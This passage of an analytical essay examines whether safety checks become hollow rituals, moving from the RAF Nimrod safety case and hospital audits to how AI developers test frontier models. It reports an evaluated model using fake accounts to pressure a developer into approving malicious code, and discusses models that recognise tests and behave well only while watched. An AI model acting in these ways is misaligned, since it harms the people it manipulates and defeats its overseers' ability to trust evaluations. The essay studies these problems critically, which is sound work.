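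His executive summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what followed. BAE Systems listed the hazards but left 40% of them "open" and 30% "unclassified". The risk of a fire from the hot-air duct, labelled H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

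The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, and it signed off the work without reading the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an improperly briefed representative to the critical meeting and approved the work without reading any of the reports. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team later went through the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable".

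The safety case was also wrong about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator that the ministry set up after the review, lists some of the errors:

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detected and suppressed fires in the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight |
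| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover every part |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

People who flew or maintained the Nimrod could easily have corrected most of this table. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

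The ministry also gave people little reason to look harder. It was trying to cut the cost of military support by 20% in five years. A former senior RAF officer told the review that people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but that by 2004 they had to be on top of their budget. A signed safety case satisfied the regulations, while one that exposed a serious fire risk would have created an expensive problem with an aircraft the RAF badly needed in Afghanistan.

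Some of these failures were not ritual compliance. BAE Systems misled its customer, according to Haddon-Cave, and an adviser who signs off reports without reading them has skipped the check. But the failures resemble ritual compliance in the assumption that came before them, which was that the aircraft was safe anyway. People who believed this thought they were writing down something they already knew, so they had no reason to expect to learn anything from the work. In terms of the six links from danger to record, they started with the claim and worked backwards.

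British and American accident investigators confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's inquiry, although most of the wreckage had disappeared and BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The team preparing the safety case had already identified the hazard, H73, and received a fresh warning in November 2004, before they had finished, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. This weakens a better objection, that Haddon-Cave knew where the fire had started, whereas the team had to find that danger among many others.

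People study the Nimrod safety case because the aircraft was lost. Other safety cases may have been just as bad without anyone dying, and some were presumably good. But Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of military safety cases, including auditors who checked how a safety case had been produced but not whether it was right. Witnesses had made much the same complaints to an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash several years earlier. Even so, Haddon-Cave told an audience in 2017 that safety cases were "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to help write them, and he wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

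### When a ceremony becomes real

The problem persisted after reform. Haddon-Cave had complained of "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper", and the Military Aviation Authority later acknowledged that safety cases were still too often a store of evidence with nothing to connect it to the claim that an aircraft was safe. These cases are a purer example of ritual compliance than the Nimrod safety case, because nobody was hiding anything and, according to the Authority, people had produced them with good intentions.

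A procedure adopted for show can also come to guide decisions. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting system to satisfy outsiders but went on allocating money in the old way. To keep up appearances, it had to hire people who knew how to operate the official system. These new staff believed in the system, and as they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to use it for real decisions.

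A rule that exists mostly on paper can be enforced without becoming useful, as happened at an American primary school that Tim Hallett studied for two years and described in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had officially accepted that teachers should be accountable for their work, but this made little difference in the classroom until a new principal began to enforce it. Teachers then lost routines they had relied on and no longer felt sure what was expected of them, and the school fell into conflict.

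These two studies are a good reason not to dismiss a hollow promise, since somebody gets the job of keeping it. But both organisations began by ignoring their own rules. In ritual compliance, people already follow the rule, so enforcing it more strictly would not make it serve its purpose better. Tilcsik's mechanism could still help if the new people care about the purpose and have the authority to change the procedure, but not if they just run the same test as faithfully as before.

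### Does the process operate at AI developers?

Two of its conditions clearly hold for AI. An AI model's safety is even harder to observe than a factory's, because the worst outcomes that developers test for have not happened and the models keep changing. Outsiders also ask for evidence of activity, as governments did in Seoul and now require by law.

It is much less clear what developers reward. An evaluation team that finishes on time allows a launch to go ahead, while one that finds a serious problem may delay it, so managers have an incentive to prefer a clean result. There is no good evidence on whether they act on that incentive, or on whether an evaluator who reports an alarming score gets thanked or gets the treatment that the ward managers feared. It is also not known whether customers and regulators reward a long system card more than an informative one.

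There is some evidence against the last step, in which the activity continues whether or not it works. Anthropic openly dropped tests that no longer influenced its judgement, and OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra in response to SecureBio's findings. An organisation that cared only about the performance of a check would have had little reason to do either. Still, the companies or their testers chose to publish these cases, so they have the same selection bias as Power's examples, but in the opposite direction.

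Developers should have an advantage over the Nimrod team because they do most of the testing themselves, on the model they are about to release, and the outside specialists they invite also use it directly. The Nimrod safety case missed a basic fact about the hot-air duct, but nobody could spend a day using a model and remain unaware of something that basic about it. The people who approve the launch may be in a weaker position, because they could know the model mainly from a presentation, much as the Nimrod project team knew the hazards.

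The assumption that a model is safe anyway is more worrying. A developer that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe could easily come to expect the next evaluation to confirm that the model is safe. This would be less excusable than the RAF's assumption, because the RAF had been flying the same aircraft for 30 years, whereas each new AI model can do things that its predecessors could not. Their clean record is therefore weaker evidence that the new model is safe.

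To find out whether evaluators have begun to think this way, someone would need to spend months with the staff at an AI developer and ask them what each of their tasks is for, as Provan and colleagues did with safety professionals.

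## From test result to safety claim

Outsiders may never get to spend months with an AI developer's staff, but they can read what it publishes. Since 2025, several groups have reviewed system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks to see how developers get from a test score to the claim that a model is safe enough, and they often could not follow the reasoning.

A result supports a safety claim only if a dangerous model would have been less likely to produce it. In terms of odds,

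odds of danger after the test = odds before the test × P(result | dangerous) / P(result | not dangerous).

If dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to produce the result, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Published reports show five ways the step from result to claim can fail: no stated result would count as dangerous, the test is saturated, the threshold's meaning is not explained, the conclusion depends on a judgement made outside the test, or the model may have recognised the test. In all five cases, staff could have run the test flawlessly.

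### No stated result would count as dangerous

When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have crossed its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as close to saturation, and the model matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three.

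Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks developers' safety practices, thought these scores suggested that o3 was already dangerous. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise, or what result would have changed its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) makes similar complaints about Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind had concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities because it did not "consistently or completely" get people through the key stages of making a weapon. The only scores it published were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

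Stein-Perlman argued from examples. In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti published a more systematic comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that they had helped to write. For most of the tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion independently, and all three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

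Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight partly met. None of the three reports met the remaining seven, which include describing concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Individual tests did much worse. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats, but did not publish the results.

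A developer may have set a condition without publishing it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests without explaining how they would combine. The STREAM comparison therefore shows that developers disclosed little, but we can't tell from it whether their staff had in mind what result would count as dangerous.

Stein-Perlman thinks companies could easily explain what would change their minds. They could write something down, but naming a score that staff would stand by is harder when nobody knows how well a score predicts how much a model would help someone build a real weapon. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together. They ask it to publish, in advance, an example of evidence that would signal a higher risk than expected, and to revise that example as it learns more.

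### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. Easy tests are useful while models fail them, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to be much help in making a biological weapon. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer make this argument, but passing an easy test does not show that the model is dangerous.

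The test format sometimes causes saturation. OpenAI gave o3 and an older model, o1, an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which they had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

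A low score rules out an ability only if the testers got the model to do its best, which researchers call elicitation. Stein-Perlman collected examples of poor elicitation, which he says he cherry-picked. Meta gave a model a set of cyber tests, and other researchers later raised the score on those tests from 5% to 100%. Meta correctly concluded that the model was not dangerous, but its tests did not support that conclusion. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

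Allowing several attempts makes a large difference because successes accumulate. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed on this basis, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model. It later reported results from single attempts.

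Better elicitation and harder formats have not kept up with the newest models. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on the trend across earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

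METR wanted an upper limit but could not get one with the tasks it had. This is a hard scientific problem, and METR explained it openly.

### Thresholds with no explained meaning

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because the model might have been able to help with biological weapons. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without those safeguards. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its biology tests, but Stein-Perlman says that it mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on, and that at least two of the thresholds were absurd. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that does not establish whether Sonnet 4 was dangerous.

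The thresholds for the cyber tests were even vaguer. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at them, without saying how many they would have to solve. Anthropic treated one group of tests as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better on them than its predecessor, which had passed two out of three.

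A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended very high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use outside it. This is plausible, and it would justify setting a threshold well above the experts' score. But a developer that relies on this argument should state it openly, because otherwise readers cannot tell a considered threshold from one raised after the results were known.

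Vague thresholds often come from the safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published quotations and reasons for all 780 judgements. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

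Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable, so a developer could sincerely claim to have met its own standard whatever its tests found. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

These scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and the comparison is demanding because it is with an industry that has decades of accidents to learn from. The overall ranking is less useful than the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance, such as who decides and who audits, but only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can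 borrow governance from other industries, while the analysis may need methods that nobody has finished developing. On that reading, the vague thresholds are largely a scientific problem, but the seven companies that scored zero on internal audit have less of an excuse because they could borrow that practice.

### Judgement in place of a test

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of whether they could work autonomously. Anthropic still had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, so it asked 16 employees. It relied mainly on their answers when it concluded, in that month's risk report, that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low.

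METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so even a unanimous result from all sixteen respondents could not show that the chance was very low.

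Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It disclosed to METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended. METR objected to Anthropic's sentence about the participants and expected Anthropic to correct it.

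Anthropic followed up only on the survey answers that implied more risk, so someone who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer would not have been contacted. Anthropic had good reason to check surprising answers, and METR, which saw summaries of the follow-up conversations, found no sign of strong pressure. The survey's introduction also described it to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

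METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that wasn't in the original report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Months of public use without incident are good evidence, but developers can't have that evidence before they release a model.

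People were clearly thinking about Opus 4.6, so this is fairly far from ritual compliance. But the claim was much more precise than the answers justified.

Outside review only partly solves the problem, because the reviewer may depend on the developer for information. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1's research abilities mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text for the system card. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can take it into account.

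### Tests the model may recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is seriously misaligned, and that a misaligned model would misbehave somewhere in the tests 90% of the time while a well-aligned one never would. If the tests find nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1%. Now suppose a misaligned model has an 80% chance of recognising the tests and behaving perfectly throughout. A clean result then lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show how recognition can remove most of a test's value while the recorded result stays the same.

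Researchers can find it hard to tell why a model does better on a safety test. During an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but not if it came from awareness of being evaluated.

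Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe". In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

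Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

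The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model. The alternative is to argue that the model behaves well, but this argument is undermined when models can recognise tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent, with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. A team could take every result seriously and still not know whether its model might try to undermine human control.

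### What developers disclose and what they withhold

Anthropic's published self-criticism counts in its favour. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other admissions, including that Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and let unmonitored agents access sensitive resources.

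Developers also have security reasons for withholding details. The Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Publishing the questions could help someone build a weapon or let future models learn the answers in training. But without an example, a reader cannot tell whether the test asked for simple facts or for a workable plan. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example with the dangerous details removed. If a developer cannot safely publish how it elicited the model's best performance, they suggest showing the details to an independent body that can publicly vouch for them.

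Commercial secrecy is harder to defend as a safety measure, and it can hide more. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

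METR, which had access to the private material, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public still cannot examine much of the basis for such judgements. In METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

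Anthropic's staff had evidently thought hard about the factor of two, and their private doubts were reasonable, but the public sentence did not include those doubts. Someone who had only the public report might have wrongly suspected that nobody had looked closely.

Reports seem to be improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that they had become more detailed over time, though they did not measure this, and outside reviewers now see material that the public does not. Not all frameworks have improved, however. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened a company's commitments without a clear justification.

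### Which failures suggest rote work?

A reviewer with private access can help separate the possible explanations. If the reviewer finds careful reasoning that the public report left out, the problem was thin disclosure, as with the factor of two. If the reviewer cannot answer the question either, as when METR tried to find the limits of Mythos 5, the problem is that the science is hard. A check is rote only if people knew, or could easily have found out, that its result could not support the claim, but kept using it in the same way.

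The closest example, from a footnote in Stein-Perlman's post, is Anthropic's use of its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called the test saturated and wrote that it no longer considered it a valid way to rule out danger. In its next major report, on Claude 4, Anthropic gave results from the test again and said the models were below the threshold, without repeating the warning or explaining the omission.

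This looks like a procedure that continued after the reason for it was gone. But Anthropic may have changed the test or changed its mind, and Stein-Perlman allows that some unexplained choices of this kind could be justified. This is also only one of many tests.

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University asked people who build safety benchmarks what purpose the benchmarks serve in practice. A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of prompts and a scoring method. The researchers held five interviews of about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. One interviewee said it was generally unclear what a good or bad score meant, except that it let a company say "oh, my product is okay". He saw many published benchmarks as part of public relations campaigns.

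The interviewees who worked in industry described evaluations that informed important decisions. These evaluations were internal, changed constantly, and drew on red teaming, user logs and feedback, but did not include published benchmarks. Only one of the five regularly updated his own benchmark. He gave each set of prompts an "expiration date" because anything published soon ends up in developers' training data. The others had not updated theirs and had no plans to, partly because it was expensive and partly because, as one explained, he did not know whether anybody was using his.

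A sample of five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts and social media, cannot show how common this is. The participants also worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Weapons-related tests may have a clearer purpose. Still, the participants' accounts suggest that a company could run its published tests largely for show while learning a good deal from tests it never publishes. If so, the published scores would be a poor guide to how seriously its staff take the evidence.

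## From safety claim to release decision

Outsiders who cannot follow a developer's reasoning can still look at whether, after an evaluation, the developer delays a release, restricts who can use the model, or changes the model. If evaluations rarely lead to these actions, they may have stopped informing decisions, although the same pattern would appear if the models had all been safe.

### How developers respond to outside findings

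*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 18 November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for such responses. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models.

The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Using the developers' frameworks was sensible because it makes it harder for companies to object that they never accepted the standard. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the study's criteria for significant risk.

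For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Under this definition, a company that fixed a problem privately counts as not having responded, and so does one that announced a fix without saying who had found the problem. When SecureBio reported GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals, OpenAI supplied a corrected model before launch. That happened too late for the study, but SecureBio's account of it would not have been enough to count as a response anyway. OpenAI itself would have had to describe the change and give SecureBio's finding as the reason.

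The 14% with a documented response is therefore a minimum. If developers had privately fixed half of the other 154 problems, they would have responded to 57% of the significant findings, and the public record would look the same. Developers sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, since describing a repair can show attackers where to look. But a company usually benefits from announcing that it has fixed a dangerous flaw, so it is hard to believe that developers quietly fixed nearly all of the 154.

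Doing nothing can also be the right response. A developer may have good reason to dispute a result, or may already have withdrawn the model. A finding that appears after a launch cannot change the decision to launch, but it can still lead to a new safeguard.

The study covers only outside evaluators, who run a minority of the evaluations that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. A developer could ignore most outside reports and still take its own tests seriously, or the reverse.

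Governments did not make up for the missing responses. Casper and his colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. They conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond, and their data can't support a stronger claim. Firmer conclusions would be easier to draw if developers replied in writing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a developer could publish which of an assessor's recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible and what the deadlines are, and then report its progress.

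### Who acts on a red team's findings

Public records cannot show what happens to a finding inside a company. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Some worked for technology companies or outside contractors, and others were university researchers. They had tested products such as a bot that comments on social media posts, an app for trying on clothes virtually and a weather forecasting system.

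In a typical company, the red team writes up its findings for a "blue team", which defends the system and often consists of the developers who trained the model. In several organisations, the same people did both jobs. Either way, the people who have to act on a finding are often those whose work it criticises. They also tend to outnumber and outrank the people who found it. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and at another organisation the whole red team was four part-time interns.

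Red teaming also tends to come late. Eleven interviewees said it began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework and a missed deadline. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

The leadership's attitude to testing the weather system changed quickly. The testers first got the system to produce reports of invented disasters, which the leadership thought might make good promotional material. The testers then got in through a back door and paused the system's weather sensors. The blue team could not repair the flaw because it was part of the system's basic design. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

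Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. It differs from ritual compliance because managers who are angry about a result have understood it. But a red team that has met this resistance once could learn to run an exercise that looks thorough and upsets nobody, and its successors might never know that the exercise used to be different.

The researchers use "organisational inertia" to describe an earlier problem, in which a red team finds little because its surroundings discourage it from looking hard. One interviewee said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, where the defenders expect them. Another described a manager who told testers not to bother with attacks already documented online because the engineers would have fixed those, although a red team should be checking whether they had.

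What the paper calls organisational mediocracy, or doing the minimum that a regulator will accept, comes closest to ritual compliance. An engineer at an online shop said that her company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety, so "we'll aim to be the second least". An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any of them. A tester can work through such a list conscientiously and learn nothing about a danger that isn't on it.

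An outside standard had more effect on the virtual fitting app. Its early test results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, and the tester said this put the team under a lot of pressure. Unlike most of the red teams, which could only write a report, Apple could refuse to carry the app.

The sample is small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and then through other participants. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and they mostly tested for offensive or misleading content under Chinese rules. The researchers did not hear from most of the managers the participants complained about. So the interviews show how findings can get lost, but not how often this happens, let alone whether it happens to tests for biological weapons at the largest developers.

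### When people agree with the findings

An organisation can welcome a finding and still do little about it. After a serious failure in 2006, a Dutch university hospital redesigned its internal safety audits so that they would lead to improvements. Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2018), in *Process evaluation of the effects of patient safety auditing in hospital care*, followed eight departments through the new system. Auditors, most of them doctors, interviewed dozens of people in each department and reported the problems they found. Each department head then wrote an improvement plan, and auditors returned 15 months after the first visit to check on progress.

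The eight departments had completed 17 of their 81 planned improvements, or 21%. The researchers counted "nearly implemented" improvements as incomplete, so the departments had done more than this figure suggests. They had mostly finished tasks such as managing medical devices better and writing down how care should be given, but most of their plans to reorganise care that involved several specialties, recruit staff or improve cooperation between departments were unfinished.

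The cause was a shortage of time and staff, not cynicism about the audit. About 82% of the staff who answered a survey had found it a positive experience, and 86% of department heads thought it added value, though 36% felt the preparation was out of proportion to the benefit. The audit report took about three months to arrive and the plan another three, which left about nine of the intended 15 months for the work. One manager complained that preparing for the auditors' return took people away from the improvements the auditors were coming to check.

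The effect on patients was uncertain. The companion paper, *Effects of patient safety auditing in hospital care* (2018), reviewed the records of patients at higher risk. The share harmed by their care fell from 36.1% to 31.3%, and the share with preventable harm from 5.5% to 3.6%, but neither fall was statistically significant. Medication safety improved, while the staff's safety culture did not change. The study had no comparison group, so the improvements may have had other causes.

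If AI developers are like this hospital, some of the 154 unanswered findings may have reached people who agreed with them but had no engineers to spare. That problem would need a different remedy than ritual compliance does. A developer can at least hold back a new model until the repairs are finished, whereas a hospital cannot close its cardiology department for 15 months while it reorganises.

Hospital research also gives a rough idea of how many fixes go unrecorded. *Can hospital audit teams identify case management problems, analyse their causes* examined five hospitals in Benin that reviewed cases in which a woman had nearly died in pregnancy or childbirth. Staff carried out solutions for at most 19.3% of the problems they identified, but documented them for only 8.5%. If AI developers left fixes unrecorded at the same rate, the 14% in the Belfer Center study would correspond to about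 32% actually being fixed. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate in such a different setting, but the calculation shows that undocumented fixes could more than double the figure and still leave most findings without a response.

Action after an audit does not prove that the audit caused it, either. *Enhancing national audit through addressing the quality improvement capabilities of feedback recipients* studied how six English hospitals responded to a national audit of dementia care. At each hospital, about three people reviewed the results, and the doctors or nurses in charge wrote a local action plan. They often focused on the audit's national recommendations, and the study found little evidence that the hospital's own results had informed its plan. A hospital could have written much the same plan without collecting any data. Similarly, after a test, an AI developer may add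 a safeguard that it would have added anyway.

### One week for GPT-4o

The best-known complaint about a rushed evaluation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big opportunity to apply its new safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that July that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had invited staff to a launch party. Three people told the newspaper anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

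OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It said it had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but was "not the best way to do it".

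Other details in the same article suggest that the test was more than a formality, despite the party. The testing team saw that time would be short, so in April it agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. An alarming result could therefore have changed which model OpenAI released without cancelling the launch. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

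The step from the result to the conclusion was weaker. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the scores and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them. Even some of the critics had expected the model to pass. A group that expects a pass and has a few days to review the evidence will probably notice an obvious failure but could easily miss a subtle one.

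OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but the evidence that it has done so is mixed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists a Financial Times report from April 2025 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. But in the autumn of 2026, SecureBio alone had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. This doesn't show that testing in general now takes longer, because one outside group's access is not directly comparable with a whole programme of internal tests. The clearest change is that OpenAI has since let a test result slow it down.

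### Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic altered two releases on safety grounds before OpenAI's delay in 2026. The first was Claude Opus 4, which got stronger safeguards in May 2025 while Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Anthropic would presumably have treated the two alike if it had decided to protect its next generation of models more heavily regardless of test results, so something about the individual models affected the decision.

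It is less clear that a test score led to the decision because, as Stein-Perlman complained, Anthropic mostly did not say which tests mattered. Anthropic would have known that Opus 4 was the more capable model before testing either model on questions about viruses. The biology tests may have been decisive, or they may only have not contradicted a judgement about the models' general ability. Either way, the decision changed how Anthropic released Opus 4, but not whether it released the model.

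The company gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, when it restricted access to its best model to a handful of organisations and went without most of the possible customers. When it released a safer version to the public in June, Anthropic manager Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

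Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was that no existing safeguards were enough, which a capability test alone could not establish. A high score might show that the model needed safeguards, but someone still had to judge that the existing ones would fail. The restriction ended when Anthropic had new safeguards to put in place, as we would expect if the stated reason was the real one. But a company that had always planned to launch in stages could have followed the same timetable.

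### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

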